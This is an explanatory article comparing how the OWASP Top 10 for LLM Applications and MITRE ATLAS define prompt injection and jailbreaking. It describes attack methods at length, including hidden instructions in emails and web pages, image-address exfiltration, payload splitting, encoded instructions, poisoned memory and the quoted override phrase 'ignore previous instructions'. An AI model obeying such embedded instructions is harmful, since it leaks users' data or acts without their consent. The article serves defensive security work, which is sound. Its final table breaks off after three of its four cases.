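# Prompt injection in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and MITRE ATLAS

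## What is prompt injection, and what are the two catalogues that describe it?

Prompt injection is input that makes a large language model (LLM) behave in ways an application's developer did not intend. An LLM produces text by continuing the text it receives, and developers build products on it by sending it text and acting on its output. An attacker usually writes an instruction in ordinary prose where the model will read it, and the model follows it. Many security teams take their names and categories for the problem from two public catalogues. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

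### Why a model can be injected

The developer of an email assistant writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else in the model's input. These might tell the model to summarise the inbox on request, send mail when the user wants it to, and never write to addresses outside the company. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application fetches those messages and adds them to the input. The input now contains text from the developer, the user, and everyone who wrote to the user that morning.

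The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Software converts the list of messages into that sequence and inserts special tokens to mark where each speaker begins. The markers vary from model to model, but a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running open models. OpenAI's documentation for the gpt-oss models describes one such scheme, with five roles. When instructions conflict, the roles rank from highest to lowest priority as follows: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output), tool. The fetched emails would arrive as tool output, which has the lowest priority.

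OpenAI describes the ranking as a hierarchy "that the model applies", which makes it different from a security boundary enforced by separate code. When an operating system denies a program access to a file, code outside the program blocks the access. No outside code checks that the model gives low-ranking text no authority. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the model's input as "one flat token stream" in which the model must infer which parts carry authority.

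Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models make that inference. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical web text placed inside different role markers. Because only the markers varied, the probes could learn only the trace a marker leaves. They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's smaller open models. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as user text. In the relabelled conversation, the same passages scored only 2% as user text.

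So the model seems to judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, which an attacker can control. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models, which matters because one conversation in one small model would be weak evidence. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal) leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most.

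*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had earlier found the same weakness by testing nine leading models of the time. None had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data, and putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message was not enough to keep them apart. Careful prompt wording, automatic prompt optimisation and further training also failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful.

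A different design may do better. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data, which are the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model. The same word then has a different embedding when it is data than when it is part of an instruction. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without safety training. This makes an injection less likely to work but still possible, and the application still has to identify correctly which text is data.

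Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes an earlier version of this problem in telephone networks. Voices and control signals shared a line, so a caller could whistle commands into the receiver. Engineers fixed this with a signalling system, standard from the 1980s, that moved commands to a separate channel, which current language models lack.

### Direct and indirect injection

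Suppose first that the attacker is the assistant's own user. The system prompt forbids sending mail to outside addresses, and the user tells the model to ignore that rule and send the customer list to a private account. If the model complies, this is direct prompt injection, because the injection comes from the person using the model. The victim is the company whose rule the user bypassed.

In indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives in outside content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. Suppose the user is honest and the attacker is a stranger who knows the user's email address. The stranger sends an email containing instructions for the assistant, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest message from the bank to a certain address and to leave the stranger's email out of the summary. When the user asks for the morning's mail,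 the application fetches this email with all the others. Instead of describing the instructions, the model produces a call to the send-mail function, which the application executes with the user's permissions. The user sees an ordinary summary, and the stranger never had access to the assistant.

The harm prompt injection can do depends on what the assistant can do. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that in the worst case an attacker could do anything they could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. An assistant that only summarises can mislead its user, but one that also sends mail can leak the inbox. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting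 for them. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the assistant could not send mail while reading a stranger's message, which would make it safer but less useful.

### Where the name and the indirect form come from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a prompt that asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a text from English into French. The text was an order to ignore those directions and answer with a taunt. GPT-3 answered with the taunt, and did so again when the prompt warned at length that the text might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed calling it prompt injection. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used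 GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written program inserts the user's input directly into a database command, so if an attacker types a command where a username belongs, the database runs it. Developers were building GPT-3 products the same way, by inserting user input into their prompts. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. Willison wanted a similar separation in GPT-3, with one field for the instruction and others for the data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked.

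Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to his first post saying that the separate-fields solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current language model architecture.

In David C's experience, security professionals who know SQL injection tend to assume that prompt injection is similar, and he thinks this assumption undermines their defences. The comparison explains well how the attack gets in, but it is a poor guide to preventing it, because a database has distinct commands and data, which a fix can keep apart, while a language model only predicts the next token.

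In those first examples, the attacker wrote to the model directly. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), which introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models that, much like the email assistant above, could read mail, look through the address book and send mail. One demonstration was a computer worm written in English. An incoming message instructed the assistant to read the address book and forward the message to other people, whose assistants would read it in turn.

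They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by placing instructions in parts of a web page that the browser does not display. One injection gave the chatbot only the goal of coaxing out the user's real name, and the chatbot came up with its own small talk to do so. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain jailbreak prompts, but it did not block the same prompts when they came from a web page.

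Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks are possible, not how often they succeed. The mock assistants worked on prepared content and could not reach a real mailbox. A similar attack on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was much less effective inside larger programs. They also listed a case that falls between direct and indirect injection. An attacker's website adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies, and the visitor pastes it into ChatGPT. The user enters the injection, as in the direct form, but somebody else wrote it and the user is the victim.

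### OWASP and MITRE

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes Top 10 lists that rank the main security risks in a given kind of software. Version 1.1 of its list for LLM applications (OWASP, 2023) is aimed mainly at developers, data scientists and security experts. Each entry describes the vulnerability, gives common examples, advises on prevention and mitigation, presents attack scenarios and links to further reading. Prompt injection is the first entry, LLM01. One of its scenarios resembles the email assistant example. In it, a web page contains an instruction to delete the user's emails through a plugin, and the model follows it. The entry advises that applications ask for the user's approval before sending or deleting email.

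OWASP published the third version on 4 August 2026 and again ranked prompt injection first, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means that an application gives its model more functions, permissions or independence than is safe. The inbox attack would therefore fall under at least two entries, prompt injection for the stranger's paragraph and excessive agency for the unsupervised send function.

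MITRE runs federally funded research centres and works with government and industry. Security teams know it for ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. MITRE modelled ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, on ATT&CK. According to MITRE (2023), ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

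MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) release notes record the launch of the public ATLAS website with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came directly from ATT&CK. By August 2026, ATLAS still had 16 tactics but had grown to 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a page from the security company Expel. New releases now come out monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

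ATLAS has its own vocabulary, most of it from ATT&CK:

- A **tactic** is the attacker's aim, the "why" of an action, in the phrase of Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK Tactics*. Exfiltration, which means getting data out, is a tactic.
- A **technique** is a way of reaching the aim, and a **sub-technique** is a variant of that way. LLM Prompt Injection is a technique, and the direct and indirect forms are variants of it.
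- A **mitigation** is a security concept or a class of technology for countering an attack. MITRE speaks of preventing the attack from succeeding, but against prompt injection a mitigation may only lower the likelihood or the harm.
- A **case study** documents one attack or research exercise as a series of steps, each with a technique attached. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes describe the link in the other direction: the page for a technique shows examples from the case studies that used it. Since some case studies record researchers' demonstrations, their number is not a count of crimes.

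The two catalogues therefore list different things. An OWASP entry is a risk to an application, with advice for the people who build it. An ATLAS technique is an action that an attacker takes, so the text for prompt injection, which MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* reproduces, begins with what an adversary may do. A developer would use OWASP when deciding before launch whether the email assistant should have a send function at all, while an analyst working out afterwards how the bank's message reached a stranger would use ATLAS and record the injection as the step that gave the attacker a foothold for the rest of the attack.

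## How has OWASP's definition of prompt injection changed since 2023?

In 2023, OWASP defined prompt injection as something an attacker does to a language model. The 2025 edition removed the attacker from the definition, and by 2026 the criterion was whether the model behaves in a way the application's developer did not intend. OWASP kept the identifier LLM01 throughout, so two security reports that cite LLM01 may count different things as prompt injection.

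The dates of the first three releases come from the revision history in the 2025 edition (OWASP, 2024). OWASP (2026) dates the newest edition 3 August 2026, a day earlier than the trade press did. The table below starts with a draft that Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates to May 2023. The 2026 row is based on Infosecurity Magazine and Respan (2026), which sells security testing for AI agents. The two agree on the core of the new definition.

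| Edition | What has to happen | Attacker required? | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 0.5 (May 2023) | Attackers manipulate a "trusted" model | Yes | Crafted prompts, through "multiple channels" |
| 1.0 (1 August 2023) | The model carries out the attacker's intentions | Yes | Crafted inputs, direct or from outside content |
| 1.1 (16 October 2023) | The model "unknowingly" carries out the attacker's intentions | Yes | The user, or outside sources such as websites and files |
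| 2025 (18 November 2024) | Behaviour or output changes in unintended ways | No | "User prompts"; outside sources appear only under the indirect form |
| 2026 (3 August 2026) | Behaviour changes in ways the developer did not intend | No | Any input, including tool output, images, audio, video and stored memory |

### The 2023 wording

In draft 0.5, OWASP (2023) described attackers who manipulate a "trusted" model with crafted prompts. The word "trusted" was useful because an injected model does harm mainly when people or other software act on its output. OWASP had dropped the word from the definition by version 1.1.

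OWASP's (2023) short summary of the entry was identical in draft 0.9 and versions 1.0 and 1.1. In it, crafty inputs cause "unintended actions by the LLM", with no mention of an attacker, although "crafty" suggests one. The 2023 documents therefore already contained the idea behind the 2025 definition, alongside a longer definition that depended on an attacker.

That longer definition is nearly the same in both 2023 releases. In its slides for version 1.0, OWASP (2023) wrote that crafted inputs cause the model to "execute the attacker's intentions". Version 1.1 has "unknowingly execute the attacker's intentions". Slides often shorten text, so "unknowingly" may not be a real change, and it adds little to the definition anyway. Taken literally, it would exclude cases where a model identifies an injection in its written reasoning and then follows it, which OWASP is very unlikely to have intended.

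Version 1.1 therefore sets three conditions: someone has an aim, that person crafts an input, and the model carries out the aim. The stranger's email from the previous section, which gets an assistant to forward a message from the user's bank, meets all three. If the same email only confused the assistant, so that it returned an empty summary and forwarded nothing, it would not be prompt injection on a strict reading, because it would have changed the model's behaviour without achieving the attacker's aim.

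In version 1.1, OWASP defines a direct injection as one in which a malicious user "overwrites or reveals" the system prompt. "Overwrites" is inaccurate because the developer's instructions are normally still in the input when the model disregards them. It is also meant to describe how the attack works, whereas "reveals" describes one possible result. OWASP dropped both verbs in 2025.

### The confused deputy

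In the PDF of version 1.1, OWASP described the model in indirect prompt injection as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for somebody else. For example, an attacker has no right to read the user's inbox, but the assistant does and uses that right on the attacker's behalf. This description is better because it leads readers to ask what the assistant had permission to do.

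OWASP applied the term only to indirect injection, but it also fits the first attack scenario in the same document. A customer types an injection into a support chatbot and gets it to query private data stores that the customer has no permission to open. The term fits less well when a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé and a recruiter's model then recommends the applicant. The applicant exploits the recruiter's trust in the summary but doesn't gain access to anything.

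OWASP's *LLM01*, the copy of the 2023 entry on the project's website, does not contain the phrase "confused deputy". It instead describes an indirect injection that would "cause LLM output steering to become less stable". The rest of the sentence is almost identical to the PDF's, and in both versions the attacker can then manipulate the user or other systems the model can reach. That conclusion follows from the PDF's wording but not from the website's, because an attacker wants the model to do one particular thing and unstable output would be of little use. A successful injection makes the output more predictable, at least for the attacker.

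Neither copy explains the difference, and it is unclear which wording came first. People who quote "the 2023 definition" may therefore be giving different accounts of how an indirect injection does harm. The 2025 entry uses neither phrase.

### Injection without an attacker

OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as occurring when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways". The direct and indirect forms remain, but either can now be intentional or unintentional. A direct injection may come from a malicious user or from one who triggers unexpected behaviour by accident. The point that people need not be able to see or read an injection applied to the indirect form in 2023, but now appears in the opening paragraph and covers both forms.

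The project's leaders did not say why they removed the attacker from the definition. Steve Wilson and Ads Dawson, who also led the work on version 1.1, signed a letter at the front of the 2025 edition. The letter's section on what was new covers four other entries but not prompt injection.

In OWASP's example of an unintentional injection, a company wants to identify applications written with AI, so it puts an instruction in the job description. OWASP does not give the wording, but it could be to include a certain rare word. An applicant who doesn't know this gives the job description and a résumé to a language model and asks it to improve the résumé for the job. The model follows the company's instruction as well as the applicant's, so the rare word ends up in the résumé and the company can tell that the applicant used AI.

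This is a strange example because, although the applicant delivers the injection by accident, the company wrote it on purpose, for models to follow and applicants to overlook. If the company counts as the attacker, the case meets all three conditions of the 2023 definition. The employer in the 2025 example plants an instruction for the applicant's model, much as a dishonest applicant planted one for the employer's model in the 2023 résumé scenario. OWASP calls only the 2023 applicant malicious, which may be fair, but the mechanism is the same and someone intended the result in both cases.

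A clearer example would have no planted instruction. Suppose a colleague ends an email to the user with "please forward this to the whole team before noon", and the user asks the assistant only for a summary. If the assistant forwards the email to the whole team, it has treated text it was supposed to summarise as a command, even though the colleague wasn't attacking anything or thinking about language models.

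That case is the best argument for the wider wording. The same weakness lets in both the colleague's request and the stranger's attack, and the developer has to deal with it either way. Nothing in the text reliably separates the two, since an attacker can write as politely as a colleague. Under the 2023 definition, a tester who found the problem with the colleague's request could not call it prompt injection until someone used the same weakness maliciously. The wider wording also fits the word "vulnerability" better, because a weakness exists before anyone exploits it and an accident can expose it as well as an attack can. It covers attacks that only partly succeed, too, such as the email that confuses the assistant but leaves the bank's message where it was.

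### Where the 2025 wording goes wrong

The most obvious fault in the opening sentence of OWASP's 2025 entry is the phrase "user prompts". Read literally, it excludes indirect injection, in which the injected text does not come from the user, even though the entry defines that form a few paragraphs later.

The sentence covers the stranger's email if everything that reaches the model counts as a user prompt. That charitable reading fits version 1.1, where OWASP wrote that models treat both instructions and outside data as "user-provided". But then the word "user" excludes nothing, and a developer who reads only the first sentence will probably check the chat box and forget to check the documents.

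The definition also has no clear outer limit, which is a harder problem. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and the model invents a meeting. The user's prompt has led to unintended output, so this could be an unintentional direct injection under a literal reading of the 2025 definition. OWASP surely did not mean that, because the same edition has a separate entry, Misinformation, for false output. But the definition's opening sentence isn't enough to tell the two apart.

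The verb "alter" might separate prompt injection from ordinary error, because it suggests that the input moved the model from one task to another. A model that invents a meeting is still doing its original task, but badly. This reading works less well when a user writes to an English-language support bot in French and gets an answer in French, a case the developer never considered. The input has altered the output in an unexpected way, but few people would report it as a vulnerability.

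The 2023 text gave a better basis for deciding what counts as prompt injection. In it, OWASP wrote that prompt injection is possible because models "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other". That explanation covers the colleague's email and excludes the invented meeting, regardless of anyone's intent. In 2025, OWASP instead cited the nature of generative AI and the "stochastic", or random, element in how models work. Randomness may help explain why a model sometimes invents a meeting, but not why a stranger's sentence can take control of an assistant.

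The 2025 entry includes another account of the mechanism, in which input may force the model to pass prompt data incorrectly to "other parts of the model". This is unclear, since a model has no separate part for prompts.

OWASP had a reasonable case for removing the attacker from its definition, but it also removed the explanation of what causes prompt injection. That explanation would have limited the wider definition. Without it, readers must rely on the neighbouring entries and the examples to judge what counts as prompt injection.

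### From five attack scenarios to nine

The examples are much more conventional than the definition. Eight of the nine scenarios in the 2025 edition describe deliberate attacks, and the exception is the job advert. OWASP kept three of the five scenarios from version 1.1 in altered form, dropped the other two and wrote six new ones.

OWASP dropped two scenarios. In one, a web page gets a plugin to delete the user's emails. In the other, an attacker asks a model to repeat its system prompt, then uses the stolen text elsewhere or to build a subtler attack. OWASP probably dropped the second scenario because it gave system prompt leakage its own entry in 2025.

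The support chatbot is the simplest of the three scenarios OWASP kept. In the 2023 version, the attacker combined prompt injection with flaws in software packages and an email function that did not check the model's output, and was then able to run code on the company's systems. In the 2025 version, the attacker gets the chatbot to query private data and send emails, but gains only unauthorised access and increased privileges. The newer version describes less damage but shows the injection more clearly, because the attack no longer needs a vulnerable package.

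The second example OWASP kept shows how a model with no send function can still leak a conversation. A user asks for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions. These tell the model to include an image in its answer, with a summary of the conversation in the image's address. When the user's browser displays the answer, it requests the image from that address without the user clicking on anything. If the address belongs to the attacker's server, the request delivers the private text to the attacker.

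The third is the résumé, which OWASP rewrote to illustrate payload splitting. The applicant breaks the instruction into pieces and scatters them through the document. Each piece can look harmless to a person or filter examining it alone, but the model processes them together. The recruiter again gets a recommendation that the résumé does not justify.

Besides the job advert, the new scenarios are these:

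- An attacker edits a document in the store behind a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) application, which fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. When a user's question brings up the edited document, its instructions distort the answer.
- An attacker exploits CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in an email assistant, to inject prompts, read sensitive information and manipulate the content of emails. CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws in software.
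- An attacker hides an instruction in an image that accompanies harmless text. A model that processes both follows the instruction in the image.
- An attacker adds an adversarial suffix, a string of characters that looks meaningless to a person but pushes the model past its safety measures.
- An attacker mixes languages, or writes the instruction in emojis or in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that searches for suspicious English phrases may miss it, while the model can still work out what it means.

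Of OWASP's nine scenarios, only the email assistant comes with a CVE number, which readers can use to look it up as a recorded flaw in a particular product. OWASP labels it "code injection", although its description says the attacker injects prompts. The other eight scenarios describe possible attacks but are not evidence of how often they happen. Research supports some of them. For example, the 2023 entry's reading list included a paper on adversarial suffixes a year before OWASP added a scenario about them.

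The nine scenarios overlap, and one attack can combine several of them. Direct and indirect injection differ in the route the text takes, while the job advert illustrates a lack of intent. Payload splitting and Base64 are ways of getting past a filter, and an image is a medium. If a stranger emailed an image containing half of an encoded instruction, with the other half in the message, OWASP could reasonably list the attack under four of its headings. The scenarios work better as a checklist for testers than as a list of separate kinds of prompt injection, since testers can try each route with each way of getting past a filter.

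The 2023 explanation of the cause also fits the adversarial suffix poorly, because the suffix contains no readable instruction that a model could mistake for the developer's. The suffix changes how the model responds to the request it accompanies. The 2025 definition covers this, since the model's behaviour changes in an unintended way. This favours the looser wording, although such attacks also raise the question of whether OWASP should treat jailbreaking as prompt injection.

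### The 2026 definition

OWASP revised the opening sentence of its definition in 2026. According to Respan, prompt injection now occurs when input alters the model's behavior "in ways the application developer did not intend". Infosecurity Magazine reports the same test and adds that the input may come from a legitimate user or a malicious actor. The new sentence refers to input of any kind instead of "user prompts", so it covers indirect injection without an awkward addition. It also makes clear that the developer's intentions are the ones that count.

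The definitions of direct and indirect injection are also firmer. In Respan's reading, an injection is direct when the user, or someone with the user's means of access, supplies the input. It is indirect when the model takes in outside content that the user "neither wrote nor saw". This wording doesn't cover content that the user saw but did not write, such as a web page where the user reads an odd instruction and asks the assistant for a summary anyway. The applicant with the job advert is in a similar position, but hands the text to the model, which suggests the direct form.

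Respan's list of possible inputs covers user text, retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, video, the model's intermediate reasoning and persistent memory. HackerDNA, a company that sells security training, gives more everyday examples in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, such as a wiki page or the title of an issue in a bug tracker. It also describes instructions written in Unicode characters that don't display on a screen, so the model receives hidden text that a human reviewer can't see.

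Some of what commentators present as new in 2026 appeared in earlier versions. The 2025 entry already had a paragraph on models that process several kinds of data, a warning about "cross-modal attacks" and an example scenario with an image. Respan nevertheless writes that the 2026 entry added cross-modal attacks, in which instructions hide in an image or an audio file. Invisible instructions were already in the 2023 entry. The change in 2026 seems to be one of placement and scope, since the entry moved images from a warning and an example into its definition of prompt injection and added audio and video there.

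Persistent memory is a larger change because it affects how long an attack lasts. Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next. Suppose the stranger's email tells the assistant to save a note that the user wants all messages from the bank copied to a certain address. The user deletes the email that afternoon, but the next morning the assistant reads the note at the start of a new conversation and follows it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) makes the same point about documents in a RAG store, which can affect every later conversation that draws on them. The 2025 scenario with the edited document was a version of this, but OWASP described only a misleading answer, not a lasting compromise.

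Intermediate reasoning is the least obvious item on the list. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering also takes that reasoning as input. If an injection inserts a false step, everything after it may build on that step. The experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest why this could work, since the models they tested recognised reasoning largely by its style, which an attacker can imitate.

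The third extension concerns agents. Invicti, which sells application security testing, points to connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking models to outside tools and data. Each connection brings in more text that the model reads with no boundary between trusted and untrusted content. It also lets the model take more actions, so an injection can lead to a payment or a deleted file instead of just a bad answer. The definition does not depend on agents or tools, so an injection that changes one word of a summary still counts.

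OWASP also seems to have brought back its explanation of the cause. Respan and HackerDNA both report that models have no architectural way to tell instructions from data, and Respan attributes this explanation to the 2026 entry itself. The explanation helps clarify where prompt injection ends, which the new opening sentence does not settle. An invented meeting still fits the literal definition, because no developer intends a model to invent one.

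The neighbouring entries now mark the limits of prompt injection more clearly. According to Respan, Misinformation covers output that is wrong, and Improper Output Handling covers unsafe use of the output by other software. Respan and HackerDNA both separate Vector and Embedding Weaknesses from prompt injection because those attacks exploit similarity search, not the model's "instruction-following". They draw this distinction in nearly the same words, which probably reflect OWASP's own text. If so, the working definition is narrower than the opening sentence, because an injection must exploit the model's tendency to follow instructions and a plain error belongs under another entry.

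*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io, contrasts attacks such as injection, leakage and poisoning with failures that have "no attacker in them at all", which it discusses under Misinformation. This division is easy to apply, but it would exclude the colleague's harmless request from prompt injection, as the 2023 definition did. OWASP's current wording does not support that exclusion, at least as Respan and Infosecurity Magazine report it. Even so, practitioners may well continue to sort incidents by whether they can find an attacker.

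The developer's intention is also a hard test to apply. A company that writes a precise system prompt for a billing chatbot can say whether it intended an answer about the weather. But the maker of a general assistant wants it to follow the user's instructions, including instructions in text the user pastes. When the applicant pastes the job advert, the assistant may be working as its developer intended, even though the applicant would object. The 2026 wording handles that case poorly because the model has ignored the user's wishes, not the developer's. OWASP could have named both the developer and the user, but the definition would then not settle cases where the two want different things.

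OWASP widened the range of inputs but limited the kind of system the list covers. In a September press release from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson described a shift from models that generate content to agents that act autonomously. According to Invicti, the LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications applies once the model can act by calling tools and can keep memory between sessions. An email assistant that can send mail and keep notes fits both descriptions, and Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists.

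## Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, but neither is a subset of the other. OWASP has linked them since 2023, although it has changed how it describes the link. MITRE ATLAS lists jailbreaking as its own technique, and Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, thinks people should keep the two terms separate.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. Much of the disagreement is about whose rules count. The company that trains a model teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as one for a napalm recipe. A shop that builds a chatbot on that model adds its own rules, such as never offering a discount.

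### How OWASP joined them

In the 2023 edition, OWASP wrote that direct prompt injections are "also known as 'jailbreaking'" and described attackers "jailbreaking" the system prompt. On this account, jailbreaking means escaping the application developer's instructions, not the model's safety training, so a model with no system prompt could not be jailbroken.

The 2023 wording also counted text as a jailbreak only when a user typed it, not when it arrived on a web page. OWASP's vocabulary therefore had no name for the jailbreak prompts that Greshake and colleagues got past Bing Chat through a web page.

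In the 2025 edition, OWASP classified jailbreaking as "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's input causes the model to "disregard its safety protocols entirely". OWASP adopted a broad definition of prompt injection that year, as changing a model's behaviour through input, and this includes bypassing safety measures.

OWASP's "entirely" is too strong. A model that gives the napalm recipe inside a bedtime story may refuse a plain request for it a minute later, and most people would still say the user had jailbroken it. OWASP also doesn't say whether "safety protocols" include the shop's rules or only the model's training.

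In the same paragraph, OWASP again separates the two, this time by how they are prevented. It says developers can build safeguards against prompt injection into system prompts and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks "requires ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms". Many readers of the list build on models that another company trains, so they cannot make those updates. None of the seven countermeasures in the entry is an update to training.

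The evidence on the 2026 edition is second-hand. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator relaying an article from Cybersecurity News, has a table that lists direct and indirect jailbreaks and Unicode bypasses as the main risks under LLM01. SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026) lists harmful content as a possible result of prompt injection. OWASP therefore probably still puts jailbreaking under LLM01, and may now recognise indirect jailbreaks. But TechFeed's table is too brief to show whether OWASP kept the sentence that calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection.

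The 2026 definition, as Respan reports it, would cover most jailbreaks, because few developers intend their products to give harmful information, such as how to make napalm. Respan also reports that prompt injection works because models cannot tell instructions from data. That explanation fits jailbreaks less well, because when a user talks a model out of a refusal, the request is an instruction, and the model should have declined it.

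### MITRE's separate technique

MITRE created the technique LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) in October 2023 and last revised it in May 2026, according to the July release of its catalogue data, *ATLAS* (2026). The current definition, also given in MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, covers getting a model to ignore or override its safety behaviours or guardrails and produce "outputs the model is intended to withhold".

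According to MITRE, people can jailbreak a model by prompting it or by changing the model itself, either by removing its safety mechanisms or by altering its weights (the numbers set during training). Anyone with a copy of an open model can train it further to refuse less, and people share such "uncensored" models in public registries. Jailbreaking a model by changing it needs no malicious prompt, so it cannot be a form of prompt injection.

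MITRE leaves the boundary unclear for jailbreaks that do use prompts. The first jailbreak strategy it lists is "instruction override", with the example "ignore previous instructions", which is close to Riley Goodside's original prompt injection of 2022. MITRE's entry for direct injection, *Direct*, also includes misusing a model to generate harmful content. An analyst could therefore record the same typed attack under either technique or both, and neither definition gives a rule for choosing.

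MITRE is clearer in its entry on self-replicating prompts, which are injections that make a model copy them into its output. MITRE writes that attackers typically pair such a prompt with other malicious instructions, such as a jailbreak. Here the injection gets the attacker's text into the model and spreads it, and a jailbreak is one thing that text can do.

*The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, by the security company Pillar Security, reports that OWASP and ATLAS both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. OWASP's 2025 edition does, but MITRE's current text does not support the claim about ATLAS. Pillar Security may have used an older version of the ATLAS text. insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, has different and apparently earlier wording, although it also covers attacks on the model itself.

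### Willison's objection

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, is part of his series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted input to its developer's trusted prompt. If the application doesn't join the two, the attack isn't prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model.

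Prompt injection can happen without jailbreaking, as in an accident Willison described three months later. Somebody had built a demonstration chatbot that used the documentation for Willison's software to answer questions. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because its search had retrieved release notes containing the example prompt "Pretend to be a witty gerbil" and the model followed it. This was an indirect prompt injection, but there was no attacker and no safety rule was involved.

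Taken literally, the joining test would count many ordinary jailbreaks as prompt injection. Most chat products put a system prompt before the user's message, so nearly every conversation joins trusted and untrusted text, including those where a user asks how to make napalm. A better test is whether the attack works by making the untrusted text override the trusted text.

Willison accepts that even that version leaves some attacks in both groups. His example is ChatGPT's image generator. OpenAI had written many of its restrictions into the prompt, so a user who overrides one of them has used prompt injection to get a forbidden picture. The adversarial suffixes that researchers developed as jailbreaks can also get past defences against injection, especially those that use a model to detect it.

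Willison also argued that jailbreaking had lower stakes than prompt injection. He said its most common harm was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of anyone committing a real crime with a jailbroken model's help. This was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and it is the weakest part of his case. MITRE now lists malicious commands, targeted phishing and unauthorised tool use among the things attackers may want from a jailbreak. The distinction between the two attacks does not depend on his claim about stakes, because it is based on what the attack defeats, not on how much harm follows.

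He has persuaded some people. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* credits an online discussion with Willison, Goodside and Greshake for changing its author's mind. The combined scheme has also spread to course notes from Loyola Marymount University, which list direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking as three types of prompt injection. These types overlap because direct and indirect describe where the text comes from, while jailbreaking describes what it defeats, so a jailbreak on a web page counts as both indirect injection and jailbreaking.

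### Four cases

The table applies each scheme to four attacks. A "bare" model here is one run with no system prompt or surrounding application.

| Case | OWASP 2023 | OWASP 2025 | MITRE ATLAS | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a bare model into giving a napalm recipe | Injection, but neither direct nor indirect as defined | Jailbreaking, and therefore injection | LLM Jailbreak; direct injection also fits | Jailbreaking |
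| A user overrides a shop chatbot's system prompt to get a discount | Direct injection, "also known as" jailbreaking | Direct injection | Direct injection; LLM Jailbreak if the shop's rules are guardrails | Injection |
| A web page makes an assistant leak private email | Indirect injection | Indirect injection | Indirect injection | Injection |
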